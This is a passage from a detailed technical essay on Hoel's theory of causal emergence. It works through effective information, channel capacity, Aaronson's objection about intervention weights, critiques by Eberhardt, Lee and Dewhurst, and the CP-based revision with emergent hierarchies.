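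They apply these examples to Kim's exclusion argument. They agree with Kim that causation occurs at only one level for a given system at a given time, since counting causes at two levels would count the same causes twice. But they argue that if EI is highest at a macroscale, the macroscale does the causing and excludes the microscale. List and Menzies, whom they cite along with Yablo, reach a similar result with counterfactuals. In Yablo's example, the exact shade of red was not necessary for the pigeon's peck, and degeneracy measures how often such details are unnecessary across a whole system. Their conclusion follows only if causation occurs at the scale with the highest EI, an assumption the calculations do not test.

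### Macroscales as codes

Hoel's 2017 paper uses Claude Shannon's theory of communication to explain why a less detailed description can have higher EI. In that theory, a *channel* is anything that turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, such as a noisy telephone line. A table of those probabilities has the same form as a transition matrix, so a system can be treated as a channel from its present state to its future state. EI is then the information the channel transmits when all inputs are equally likely.

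A smaller version of the eight-state system has four states. The system moves at random among the first three, and if it starts in the fourth it stays there. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, a preprint of the paper, describes using this system to send a message of twelve binary digits. If the four states stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, each step carries two digits and the message takes six steps. But the first three states get mixed up, so only 0.81 of the 2 bits sent at each step arrive. If the first three states all stand for 0 instead, and the fourth for 1, the message takes twelve steps but arrives without errors, at 1 bit per step.

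This second code works because it ignores differences that noise would destroy. If the system moves from one of the three random states to another, the message is still 0. Hoel concludes that a macroscale is an error-correcting code because each macrostate has several microstates, and random movement among them does not change the macrostate. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) keeps this explanation.

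Shannon defined the *channel capacity* as the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(X)} I(X;Y)$$

Hoel defines a system's *causal capacity* as the largest EI that any of its possible descriptions has. Moving to a macroscale changes the probabilities with which the analyst sets the microstates. In the four-state system, these probabilities go from 1/4 for every state to 1/6 for each of the random states and 1/2 for the fourth. Causal capacity can't exceed Shannon's channel capacity, which is the maximum over all input probabilities, because macroscales can produce only some of those probabilities.

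In another of Hoel's examples, six of the eight states lead to any of the eight with equal probability, and the other two always lead to themselves. The EI of the microscale is 0.63 bits. Hoel leaves the six random states out of the description, which also counts as a macroscale because it has fewer states, and obtains 1 bit. Grouping the six into one macrostate gives 1.21 bits. This is slightly below the channel capacity of log<sub>2</sub>(19/8) = 1.25 bits, because grouping sets the random group one time in three, and reaching capacity requires setting it 4 times in 19.

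Having more ways to simplify a system can bring effective information (EI) closer to the channel capacity. For a network of eight elements, Hoel combined coarse-graining with black-boxing and with holding some elements in a fixed state, and each addition brought EI closer to the capacity. He estimated the capacity by trying millions of random input distributions and improving them step by step.

The channel capacity is a property of the microscale's own matrix, so no macroscale can carry more information than the microscale would with the best choice of probabilities. In the four-state system, setting the microstates with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 would give 1 bit at the microscale too. The macroscale has higher EI because EI is defined with equal probabilities over the states at each scale.

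### When no macroscale can gain

The link to channel capacity also shows when causal emergence is impossible. If equal probabilities already achieve the capacity of the microscale, no macroscale can do better. By a result from Shannon's theory, this is true of a large class of systems, those with *symmetric* matrices, in which the rows are reorderings of one another and so are the columns. It is also true of systems with *weakly symmetric* matrices, in which the rows are reorderings of one another and the columns all add up to the same total.

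Hoel's condition differs from the ordinary mathematical definition of a symmetric matrix, which stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. The eight-state matrix is symmetric in the ordinary sense and still shows a gain. It fails Hoel's condition because its last row contains a single 1, while each of the other rows contains seven entries of 1/7.

A noisy system can satisfy the condition. Suppose that four states form a ring, and at each step the system stays put or moves to the next state, each with probability 1/2. The EI of the microscale is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Grouping neighbouring states into two pairs gives a macroscale that stays in the same pair with probability 3/4, and its EI is only 0.19 bits. Causal emergence requires noise or degeneracy to be unevenly spread, but here all four states are equally noisy, so a macroscale cannot give more weight to less noisy states.

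The condition also covers every *permutation*, a matrix in which each state leads to exactly one state and no two lead to the same one. A permutation has an effectiveness of 1 and the highest EI its size allows. Zhang and colleagues prove that permutations are the only transition matrices that can be run backwards, meaning that their inverses are also valid transition matrices. They find that EI rises as a matrix gets closer to a permutation, so they describe causal emergence as a search for a nearly reversible macroscale. They also warn that the best macroscale may not be unique or dynamically consistent.

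The 2013 paper gives two quick tests that apply to any matrix. A macroscale can't have a higher EI than the microscale if its effectiveness is no higher than the microscale's, or if the microscale's EI exceeds log<sub>2</sub> of the number of macrostates. The second test rules out the XOR circuit's macroscale, which has an EI of 2 bits and an effectiveness of 0.5. It has only 16 states, so its EI can't exceed 4 bits, while the microscale's EI is 7.43 bits.

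Permutations matter because many physicists regard the fundamental laws as reversible. If each state of the universe has exactly one successor and one predecessor, no macroscale can have a higher EI than the lowest level. In her commentary for the reprint of the 2013 paper, Sara Imari Walker asks whether causal emergence could still occur if one started from the deepest layer of physics instead of a description that is already macroscopic.

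Hoel replies that whether physics is like this is an open question. Even if it is, the result would apply only to completely isolated systems, and real ones are exposed to outside noise. The theory would also still help scientists choose a scale when they don't know or can't model the microscale. These are good reasons to use EI in studying a brain, which is warm, open and impossible to describe particle by particle. They are less useful against Kim, who could include the surroundings in the system and ask what causes the hand to move at that level. The outside noise would then be part of the physical state, and if the laws are reversible, the gain in EI would disappear.

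## Whether the gain comes from the choice of interventions

In the eight-state system, EI rises from 0.54 bits to 1 bit when an analyst groups the seven random states. Hoel and his colleagues attribute the rise to the macroscale, but the grouping also changes how often each microstate occurs, and critics think this change explains the whole rise. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in a June 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. Quanta Magazine had just quoted Hoel as calling causal emergence "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real", meaning the description of a person as acting for reasons.

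### One system scored four ways

Aaronson objects that the two EI values answer different questions. One is how much an analyst can affect the future by choosing evenly among eight states, which sets the fixed state one time in eight. The other is how much the analyst can affect it by choosing evenly between two, which sets the fixed state half of the time. To find out what the grouping itself contributes, one has to score both scales with both sets of weights:

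| | Fixed state set 1 time in 8 | Fixed state set half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Eight microstates | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |
| Two macrostates | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |

Grouping the states makes no difference in either column, while changing the weights adds 0.46 bits in both rows. Hoel and his colleagues compare the 0.54 in the first row with the 1 in the second, so the weights account for their whole gain. Grouping makes no difference under other weights either. If the analyst puts the system in the fixed state with probability q, the score at both scales equals the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, because the next state shows only whether the system was in the fixed state. Aaronson's own example, in which the first seven states all led to the first one and the eighth led to itself, had no noise but produces the same four numbers.

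A theorem called the *data processing inequality* shows that the example is typical. According to the theorem, processing a message cannot add information about its source. Someone who reads a summary of a letter can't learn more about the writer than someone who reads the letter, because the second reader could always write the summary. In symbols, if Z depends on X alone, then

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

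A macrostate depends on the microstate alone, so it can't carry more information about the future than the microstate does. An early commenter on the post asked how EI could rise, given this theorem. Aaronson answered that the theorem applies only if the macroscale's weights come from adding up the microscale's weights, and Hoel's definition drops that condition.

The change in EI from the microscale to the macroscale therefore has two parts. First, the analyst keeps all the microstates but gives them the weights that the macroscale implies, which may raise or lower EI. Then the analyst groups the states, which can lower EI but not raise it. If the macroscale has more EI than the microscale, the new weights must have produced the increase.

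### Hoel's defence: a separate trial at each scale

Hoel replied in the comments and then at greater length on his own site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He granted that the microscale scores 1 bit with the macroscale's weights but denied that anyone should give it those weights. To find out whether a switch controls a bulb, an experimenter runs a randomised trial, setting the switch up or down with equal probability. If the bulb stays off 20% of the time when the switch is up, the trial gives 0.61 bits. Finding out what the atoms do would require a different trial that sets every arrangement of atoms equally often. Similarly, a trial of cancer treatments randomises the treatments without randomising the many microstates that make up each one. Hoel thinks that each scale deserves its own trial, and that comparing scales means comparing the results of those trials.

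He then considers two ways of using a single distribution for both scales. The first is to set the microstates equally often and let the macrostates inherit the resulting weights. A light switch's score would then depend on how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". If three times as many counted as "up", a switch that worked perfectly would score 0.81 bits instead of 1, and fitting a new handle could change the score again. In practice, people find out whether a switch controls a light without counting its atoms. Under this method, a neuroscientist who wanted to know how far a drug weakens the connection between two neurons would also first have to count the subatomic states that make up "firing".

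The second way is to pass the macroscale's weights down to the microscale. Hoel's example is a system of four elements, A, B, C and D, with a macroscale that leaves out D. If the microscale has to receive the same interventions, the analyst must leave out D there too, and the result is no longer the microscale. He concludes that a critic must either let each scale have its own interventions, which makes causal emergence possible, or refuse to compare scales, which leaves no grounds for saying that the microscale always has the most effective information. He also thinks the data processing inequality is irrelevant, because it limits what a receiver can extract from a message that has already arrived, whereas a macroscale is a choice of which inputs to send.

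The light switch is a good argument against inherited weights, but it doesn't affect the other comparison. An experimenter who flips a switch at random also puts its atoms into some arrangement each time, with some probability, even if nobody knows what it is. Under those probabilities, the arrangement of the atoms carries at least as much information about the bulb as the switch's position does. In a final comment, Aaronson names two comparisons that would make sense. One uses the system's natural distribution at both scales. The other lets the experimenter pick the best distribution for the macroscale and then uses the matching one at the microscale. The microscale does at least as well in both. Hoel lets the experimenter choose only at the macroscale, which Aaronson calls "an unholy hybrid". As the example of the missing element D shows, the second comparison is awkward when a macroscale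 drops elements, but coarse-graining the eight-state system drops none. The analogy with codes doesn't help Hoel either, since a good code lets a sender reach a channel's capacity but can't increase it.

A commenter signing as Will gave two examples that make Hoel's own choice of weights look as arbitrary as the one he rejects. In the first, a wire turns a device on when its voltage is high and off when it is low. With one macrostate for the high voltages and one for the low, EI is 1 bit. If the analyst splits the high voltages into two macrostates, EI falls to 0.92 bits, and splitting the low voltages as well brings it back to 1, though neither split corresponds to anything in how the wire works.

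In the second example, Will puts a cup of hot tea and a jug of cold milk next to a system and mixes them just enough to give every macrostate the same number of microstates. The tea has no effect on the system, but the macroscale's advantage disappears. To see why, suppose the fixed state in the eight-state system turns out to be seven states, among which the system moves at random. Each group now contains seven microstates, and the EI of the microscale is 1 bit. The macroscale behaves as before and its EI is also 1 bit, so there is no longer any causal emergence. The size of the causal emergence depended on how many microstates each macrostate contained, which is the kind of counting Hoel wanted to avoid.

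Another commenter, Greg Ver Steeg, proposed a score that avoids the dispute over weights. It divides the channel capacity at each scale by log<sub>2</sub> of the number of states. The two macrostates still score higher than the eight microstates (1 against 1/3), but only because there are fewer of them, since both scales have a capacity of 1 bit. Kim could accept this result because it concerns only how economically the system is described.

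### Ambiguous interventions and the time step

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object to Hoel's practice of averaging evenly over a macrostate's microstates. If the microstates have different effects, the average may not describe any of them. Total cholesterol, for example, combines HDL and LDL. If one protected the heart and the other harmed it, the effect of raising a patient's total cholesterol would depend on the mixture. Hoel's rule in effect always assumes equal parts of each. Under the same rule, the effect of setting a thermostat to 80°F would be an average over every arrangement of gas particles with the right mean energy, including very uneven ones that behave nothing like a warm room.

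They searched for small systems in which maximising EI merges states with very different effects. One of them is this:

| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The EI of the microscale is 0.6787 bits, and grouping the first two states raises it to 0.6788. The macroscale then gives the merged state a 0.15 chance of leading to state 3, although the real chance is 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2. With the macroscale's weights, the microscale's EI would be 0.75 bits, so the grouping loses information and the change in weights more than offsets the loss. Eberhardt and Lee point out that if the first row were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, maximising EI would no longer merge the two states, even though both would then lead to state 3 with the same probability and merging them would introduce no error about when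 the system gets there.

Their remedy is to group states only if they have the same or nearly the same effects, which requires the transition matrix but no intervention distribution. They also want to coarse-grain causes and effects separately. For example, predicting exactly where a football will cross the goal line requires a precise description of the kick, but a goalkeeper deciding only whether to dive left or right needs much less detail. They compare this with Yablo's requirement that a cause be proportional to its effect.

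Hoel's later rule that a macroscale must be dynamically consistent would exclude the grouping in the table, because 0.2 and 0.1 differ. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), other researchers have added a similar safeguard, maximising EI only among macroscales that predict the microstates to a set accuracy. Dynamical consistency does not help with a second example, in which the result depends on whether *abstraction* (grouping states) or *marginalisation* (here, skipping over intermediate moments in time) comes first. Eberhardt and Lee argue that the order should not change the result.

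| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Over a single step, EI is 0.28 bits at the microscale and 0.31 bits at the macroscale, where the analyst groups states 1 and 2. Over two steps, EI is 0.0524 bits at the microscale and 0.0488 bits with the same grouping. This grouping is dynamically consistent, since states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3 with probability 0.5. The microscale has the higher EI over two steps only because the analyst observes the system half as often. Eberhardt and Lee find that abstraction and marginalisation commute only for very specific matrices.

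A defender of Hoel could answer that a system may well have different best scales over different time intervals. That is fine if EI is a guide to choosing a model, but it is harder to accept if EI is supposed to settle the level at which causation occurs, because that level should not depend on how often somebody takes a measurement.

Eberhardt and Lee also distinguish potential from actual causal emergence. A system may have a macroscale with high EI even though its real inputs never come with the weights that produce the high score, just as an inexperienced sender may fall well short of a channel's capacity. Hoel had anticipated this in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, suggesting that nature may intervene on a system with regular frequencies, some of which may match a macroscale's weights. If so, whether a group of neurons actually exhibits causal emergence depends on how often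 the rest of the brain puts it into each state, which the transition matrix does not specify.

### Emergence in the system or in the description

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that EI can be higher at a macroscale but asks whether this result is really about either causation or emergence. EI is based on an interventionist view of causation like Woodward's, so it measures how reliably an analyst can predict the results of interventions. In the eight-state system, the analyst predicts better at the macroscale after treating seven different outcomes as one. Dewhurst thinks that this supports a claim about causal explanation, and that people hoping to find new causal powers at higher levels will be disappointed.

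Even if interventions do reveal causal powers, a second problem is that any intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on the microstate beneath it. Philosophers call such interventions *fat-handed*. Dewhurst argues that any gain in causal power at the macroscale would have to be matched at the microscale, because the microscale has undergone the same intervention. Woodward's reply to Kim also answers the objection that these interventions are fat-handed, because it allows an intervention on a macrostate to affect its basis. But it doesn't answer the argument about matching gains, which the four scores for the eight-state system support. When the analyst sets the system to its fixed state half of the time, the microscale scores 1 bit too.

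Dewhurst's own proposal uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of *real patterns*, as James Ladyman and Don Ross later developed it. Roughly, a pattern is real if it supports predictions and captures something about a system more efficiently than a complete list of the details would. Which patterns do this is an objective matter, so emergence can concern descriptions and still be objective. On this reading, EI is a way to find the description that best captures a system's regularities, but "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". Anyone able to track every microstate could have made the same predictions. Dewhurst allows that if causation is nothing more than patterns of this kind, then causal emergence is as real as causation itself, although it is still weak emergence.

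This reading doesn't answer Kim's exclusion argument, since Kim allows higher-level explanations of physical causes. Aaronson instead rejects the exclusion principle. A dropped rock falls because someone let go of it, because the Earth is nearby and because spacetime is curved, and the best explanation depends on who is asking. If causes at different levels don't compete, a macroscale doesn't need a higher score to count as a cause. The 2013 paper accepts the exclusion principle, so its argument requires the macroscale to score higher.

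### Other measures of causation

On The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel concedes that nobody has proved EI is the only good measure of causation, and that a better one might show no gain at the macroscale. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) tested this by applying over a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields to the same small system.

They argue that most of these measures combine two quantities. The *sufficiency* of a cause for an effect is the probability of the effect when the cause occurs. Its *necessity* is 1 minus the probability of the effect when something else occurs instead. If a bulb always lights when the switch is up and never when it is down, both are 1. With S for sufficiency and N for necessity, several of the measures are:

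| Originator | Measure |
|---|---|
| Ellery Eells | S + N − 1 |
| David Lewis | (S + N − 1) / S |
| Patricia Cheng | (S + N − 1) / N |
| I. J. Good | log<sub>2</sub> (N / (1 − S)) |

Judea Pearl defined three measures in his own framework that, under certain simplifying assumptions, match those of Eells, Lewis and Cheng. EI belongs to the same family, because determinism and degeneracy are the information-theoretic counterparts of sufficiency and necessity. The main exception is the *bit-flip* measure, the average number of elements of the next state that change when one element of the present state flips.

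The test system has sixteen microstates in two groups of eight, and each step takes it from one group to the other. At the macroscale, which treats each group as one state, the system alternates between two states. Comolatti and Hoel varied the noise within this arrangement and the number of states that led to the same successor. Each time, they computed the measures for single transitions and for the average transition, using three intervention distributions. The first gives every state equal weight, which can give absurd results. If a plant dies because a friend forgot to water it, an analyst who gives every possibility equal weight must also blame the Queen of England, who could have watered it too. The second is the observed distribution, which gives each state the weight it has in the long run. It misses causes that never vary, as in a ring of units that copy one another and all hold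 the same value. The third, which they prefer, is a *local* distribution, which includes only states that differ slightly from the present one.

Every measure showed a gain at the macroscale for some transitions, and the gains were largest when the microscale was noisy and degenerate. Most measures also showed gains in a network of noisy logic gates. There were several exceptions:

- Average EI showed no gain with the observed distribution.
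- The bit-flip measure showed a gain in every condition, and so could not tell systems apart.
- Lewis's measure averaged out to zero.
- In systems without noise, the microscale usually scored higher.

Comolatti and Hoel discount the first exception because EI with observed weights is ordinary mutual information, which they do not regard as a measure of causation. But average EI can't rise in this system with even weights either, because the two groups are the same size. Setting the sixteen microstates equally often also sets the two macrostates equally often, so the data processing inequality applies. A gain requires groups of unequal size, and Comolatti and Hoel also tried groups of thirteen and three. If every state leads at random to any state in the other group, EI is 0.70 bits at the microscale and 1 bit at the macroscale. For EI, the study therefore supports Aaronson's diagnosis.

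The other measures behave differently. Take the system with equal groups and the most noise, where every state leads at random to any of the eight states in the other group. With even weights, Eells's measure gives:

| Cause | Effect | Sufficiency | Necessity | Eells's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One microstate | One microstate | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| One microstate | A whole group | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
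| A whole group | A whole group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here the gain can't come from a change of weights, because each group has half of the weight at both scales. The first part of the gain, from 0.07 to 0.53, comes from choosing an easier target, just as a die is more likely to land on an odd number than on a five. The second part, from 0.53 to 1, is more interesting because the effect stays the same. The group scores higher than a single microstate because no one microstate was necessary. Any of the other seven would have had the same effect. List and Menzies make the same point about pain, and Kim's defenders can again answer that making a difference is not the same as bringing an effect about.

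The agreement among the measures is weaker evidence than one might expect from their number, because most of them are formulas in the same two quantities. A macroscale that raises both quantities will therefore raise nearly all the measures. Comolatti and Hoel also built their system so that its macroscale has no noise or degeneracy, however much the microscale has. This suits a test of whether the gain is specific to EI, but it doesn't show how often real systems have such a macroscale.

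Hoel has since changed the theory in response to this debate. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, he accepts that the first version needed even weights to detect emergence and that a sound theory should not depend on them. He claims that the new version still shows gains when both scales use the observed distribution.

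## The second version of the theory: causal contributions at every scale

The 2013 theory assigned causation to the scale with the highest EI. In *Now published*, a post announcing a replacement, Hoel admits that the old mathematics had flaws, some of which only he could see. Besides relying on even weights, the theory picked a single scale and ignored the rest, although a brain seems to work at the scales of neurons, minicolumns and whole regions at once. The revised theory replaces EI with a score that does not depend on the number of states, and it gives a share of the causation to every scale that improves on the finer ones. It came out as a preprint, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, in March 2025 and in the journal *Patterns* in January 2026.

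### A score without the size term

The new score combines sufficiency (the probability of the effect given the cause) and necessity (1 minus the effect's probability without the cause). Comolatti and Hoel found both in most measures of causation. For each transition, Hoel adds the two and subtracts 1, which gives Eells's measure. The *CP* score, short for causal primitives, is the average of this measure over all transitions, weighted by how often each one happens when the analyst sets every state equally often. It runs from 0 to 1.

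In the two-state neuron, a quiet cell stays quiet with probability 0.9, and a firing cell goes quiet with probability 0.5. The transition from quiet to quiet therefore scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The transition from quiet to firing scores −0.4, because a quiet cell is less likely to fire next than a firing cell is. The average over all four transitions, weighted by their probabilities with both starting states equally likely, is 0.16.

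Hoel also uses a second version of CP, which replaces sufficiency with determinism and necessity with specificity:

$$CP = \text{determinism} + \text{specificity} - 1 = \frac{EI}{\log_2 n}$$

For the neuron this gives 0.15, close to the value from the first version. The formula is the one the 2013 theory used for effectiveness, but Hoel no longer multiplies the result by log<sub>2</sub> n. He dropped this factor, which he calls the size term, because it differs from scale to scale and so obscures how causation changes between them. A perfect dial with 256 settings and a perfect light switch therefore both score 1, whereas the dial scored higher in the first version.

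### Two groups of four

For example, a system might have eight states in two groups of four and move at each step, at random, to any of the four states in its current group. The EI of the microscale is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If the analyst treats each group as one state, EI is again 1 bit, so there is no causal emergence under the 2013 theory. CP, however, rises from 1/3 to 1, and the version of CP based on sufficiency and necessity rises from 1/7 to 1.

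Hoel does not go from the microscale to the macroscale in one jump. He follows a *path*, a series of scales in which each one merges some states of the one before, and he records the gain in CP at every step, written ΔCP. The following path merges two states at a time and alternates between the groups:

| Number of states | States left in each group | EI (bits) | Largest possible EI (bits) | CP | Gain |
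|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 | |
| 7 | 4 and 3 | 0.99 | 2.81 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 3 and 3 | 1.00 | 2.58 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 0.97 | 2.32 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The total gain in CP, 0.67, is the degree of causal emergence in the new theory. EI never exceeds 1 bit on the path. CP rises because the largest possible EI falls from 3 bits to 1, while the system's actual EI stays almost the same.

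Hoel then changes this system in fifty small steps, each making every state a little more likely to stay where it is, until all eight states lead only to themselves. Halfway through, a state stays put with probability 0.625 and moves to each of the other three in its group with probability 0.125. The microscale then has an EI of 1.45 bits and a CP of 0.48, while the macroscale still has an EI of 1 bit and a CP of 1. Grouping the states therefore raises CP by 0.52, even though it loses almost a third of the information about what happens next. The gain shrinks as the microstates become more distinct and reaches zero only at the end, when the microscale is a permutation.

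Hoel finds this gradual decline sensible and faults EI for detecting no causal emergence at any point. The choice between the two scores depends on whether a good cause should control a few outcomes perfectly or many imperfectly. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* treats every claim of emergence as relative to whichever property researchers choose to compare. On this view, the two-group system shows emergence with respect to CP but not EI. Hoel thinks CP is more than one option among many, because sufficiency and necessity recur in independently devised measures. But EI is also built from determinism and degeneracy, so the agreement among measures does not settle whether to multiply by the size term.

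As in the 2013 theory, no macroscale can improve on a microscale that is a permutation, which is a problem if the fundamental laws are reversible. Hoel now replies that only a model of the whole universe could be free of all uncertainty. He argues that nobody could intervene on such a model from outside, so causation would not apply to it. This reply rules out causes at every level, including the level of neurons, so it gives pain no causal advantage over its neural basis.

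### How the gains spread along a path

To choose a path, Hoel finds the macroscale with the highest CP, taking the one with the most states if several tie. He then follows the longest path to it through dynamically consistent macroscales. To test a macroscale for consistency, he places a random walker on each state and compares its predicted positions at the microscale and the macroscale over the next five steps. He rules out the macroscale if they differ at all.

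In his first example, four of the eight states have identical effects. Merging them one at a time raises CP from 0.66 to 1, and further merging does not increase it. The numbers match a system in which those four states move at random among themselves while each of the other four has its own successor. EI is also higher at the macroscale, at 2.32 bits against 2 at the microscale.

Hoel uses the distribution of the gains to define *emergent complexity*. If the path has L steps after the microscale, then

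$$p_i = \frac{\Delta CP_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} \Delta CP_j} \qquad EC = \sum_{i=1}^{L} p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

This is the entropy of the gains. It is 0 if a single step produces the whole gain and log<sub>2</sub> L if all L steps contribute equally. For the path in the table it is 1.73 bits, and the maximum for six steps is 2.58 bits.

Hoel contrasts two systems. The first is *top-heavy*, meaning that most of the gain comes near the coarsest scale. Its CP rises from 0.14 at the microscale to a total of 0.41, and the final merger accounts for 0.18 of that gain. These figures match a leaky version of the two-group system, in which a state stays within its group about 86% of the time. Its emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second system, one state in each group behaves differently from the other three, so the scales between the microscale and the two groups contribute more. Its emergent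 complexity is 2.56 bits, although the preprint gave 2.07.

The second system gains only 0.13 in total, about half as much as the first. Emergent complexity therefore measures how evenly the gains are spread, not how large they are. A six-step path that gained a thousandth at each step would have the highest possible score for its length.

The result also depends on the path. In the two-group system, an analyst could merge all four states of one group before merging any in the other. This path also has six steps, and every scale on it is consistent, but CP falls from 0.36 to 0.31 when the first group becomes a single state. The formula for emergent complexity is not meaningful for negative gains like this one. Hoel lists the theory's reliance on one path as a limitation.

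He also points out that the gain can be at most 1 minus the CP of the microscale, a limit computable without searching for macroscales. He suggests that large systems with enough structure may always have some macroscale whose CP is close to 1. If so, almost every large system with noise or degeneracy would be causally emergent, and the total gain would measure little more than how noisy or degenerate the microscale is. The more informative result would then be which scales produce the gain.

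### Every scale at once

*Engineering Emergence*, by Abel Jansma and Hoel, computes CP for every possible grouping of a system's states, rather than only for those along a single path. Each grouping's contribution is its CP minus the highest CP of any finer grouping that can be turned into it by merging states. Jansma and Hoel keep only the groupings with positive contributions and call the result the *emergent hierarchy*.

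Most groupings of a system's states make no causal contribution. One system of six states has a CP of 0.63 at the microscale. Grouping the states into certain pairs raises this to 0.84, while another grouping with the same number of macrostates lowers it to 0.13. A system of five states, with a source, a cycle of two and two sinks where the system ends up, has 52 possible groupings, and only five contribute. The largest contribution comes from the grouping that separates source, cycle and sinks, the one most people would choose by looking at a diagram.

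Jansma and Hoel compute all 4,140 groupings of the states in eight-state systems. A system made of two groups of equivalent states is top-heavy. Other systems are *bottom-heavy*, with most of the gains close to the microscale, or have their largest gains at scales in between. In some, which they compare to balloons, only one macroscale contributes.

Complexity now has two parts. The first is the entropy of the gains along a path, averaged over all paths through the hierarchy. The second measures how much the contributions differ among groupings that have the same number of macrostates. Consider a top-heavy system made up of three source states, a cycle of three states and two alternating sink states. It scores about the same on the first part as the system with two groups of equivalent states, but higher on the second, because some of its groupings contribute much more than others of the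 same size.

The contributions generally do not add up to the total, because groupings on parallel paths get separate credit for similar improvements. In the two-group system, there are twelve ways to merge a single pair of states within a group, and each gains about 0.02. Together they add 0.21, but any one path would count only 0.02. Jansma and Hoel say that the sum still reflects the total available in practice. They suggest that future versions could divide the total exactly, using game theory methods for sharing a coalition's winnings.

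#### Growing and building hierarchies

Jansma and Hoel also studied networks that grow one node at a time, in which each new node connects to one existing node. A parameter, α, sets how strongly new connections are biased toward nodes that already have many. Setting α = 1 is the standard way to grow a *scale-free* network, in which a few nodes have very many connections and most have few. They treated each node as a state and each connection as a possible transition, and grew five networks of 40 nodes for each value of α.

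When α was below 1, the hierarchies were bottom-heavy. Between 1 and 1.5 they shifted towards the top, and at high values of α the networks approached a star, in which every state leads to the same one. Complexity peaked near α = 1. Jansma and Hoel conclude that networks that are scale-free in the usual sense are also close to literally scale-free, because no single scale dominates their causal workings. They describe the two properties as overlapping but probably not identical, and their evidence, from five small networks of one kind, could not support a much stronger conclusion.

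A system with forty states has far too many groupings to check, so the program tries every merger of two groups, follows the few that raise CP most, and repeats. It can miss a macroscale with high CP if every path to it passes through one with low CP. The preprint of Hoel's paper suggests a different shortcut, adapted from Zhang and colleagues' work on reversibility. It uses the *singular values* of the transition matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix preserves differences between distributions in each of several independent directions. The method finds one important singular value for the top-heavy system and three for the one with intermediate structure, without searching through macroscales.

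Finally, Jansma and Hoel build systems with exactly one emergent macroscale. Their building block is a cycle of states in which the system stays put with probability 0.2 and moves on to the next state with probability 0.8. Two separate cycles of four states show how this works:

| Description of the two cycles | CP | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight states | 0.76 | 2.28 |
| Neighbouring states merged into pairs | 0.51 | 1.03 |
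| One whole cycle merged | 0.75 | 1.74 |
| Both cycles merged | 1 | 1 |

Merging part of a cycle makes it harder to predict when the system will leave the merged state, so CP falls. CP rises only when both cycles are merged completely. Jansma and Hoel say that a single macroscale drives such a system, but their procedure assigns the microscale its entire CP of 0.76, because there is no finer scale below it, and the macroscale only the remaining 0.24. The macroscale also ignores movement around the cycles, which accounts for more than half of the microscale's EI.

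#### The missing consistency test

*Engineering Emergence* does not require macroscales to be dynamically consistent. Jansma and Hoel report that checking for consistency made no significant difference to their results, but they do not show the data. The check can matter a great deal in other systems. In the earlier three-state example, grouping two states gave the wrong probability of reaching the third. That grouping raises EI by only 0.0001 bits, but it raises CP from 0.43 to 0.68 because nearly the same amount of information is divided by 1 instead of 1.58. Without the check, this inaccurate grouping counts as a substantial causal contribution.

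### Whether the weights still matter

Hoel still recommends even weights at each scale, for the same reasons as before, but he says that the new theory does not need them to detect causal emergence. His evidence is the two-group system, where he scores both scales with their long-run distributions. The macroscale's weights then come from adding up the microscale's, as Aaronson had demanded, and CP still rises. Jansma and Hoel go further and say that the earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply.

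This example is a weak test. The two groups are the same size and the weights in question are even, so adding them up gives each macrostate a weight of one half, which is what Hoel's usual rule would give as well. A better test is the system from the 2013 theory, in which seven states move at random among themselves and the eighth leads only to itself. Neither paper reports the calculation, but it takes only a few lines. Equal weights on the eight microstates are one of the system's long-run distributions, and the macroscale inherits weights of 7/8 and 1/8:

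| | Eight microstates | Two macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the next state | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| CP, from determinism and specificity | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| CP, from sufficiency and necessity | 0.14 | 1 |

Hoel is right that CP rises even with inherited weights. In the determinism version, however, the whole rise comes from having fewer states. The information is the same at both scales, but the formula divides it by log<sub>2</sub> n, which is 3 at the microscale and 1 at the macroscale. The data processing inequality implies that, with inherited weights, a macroscale's CP can be higher only because log<sub>2</sub> n is smaller. The revised theory has replaced a gain that came from the weights with one that comes from the number of states. Like Greg Ver Steeg's score, this gain shows only that the macroscale is a more economical description.

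The version based on sufficiency and necessity does better because it does not divide by the number of states. Its rise from 0.14 to 1 has two parts. The first comes from merging only the effects and keeping the eight microstates as causes. Sufficiency can only rise, since a broad effect is always at least as probable as any specific effect it includes. But the broad effect is also more likely to happen without the cause, so necessity can only fall. In this system the gain in sufficiency outweighs the loss in necessity, and CP rises from 0.14 to 0.25.

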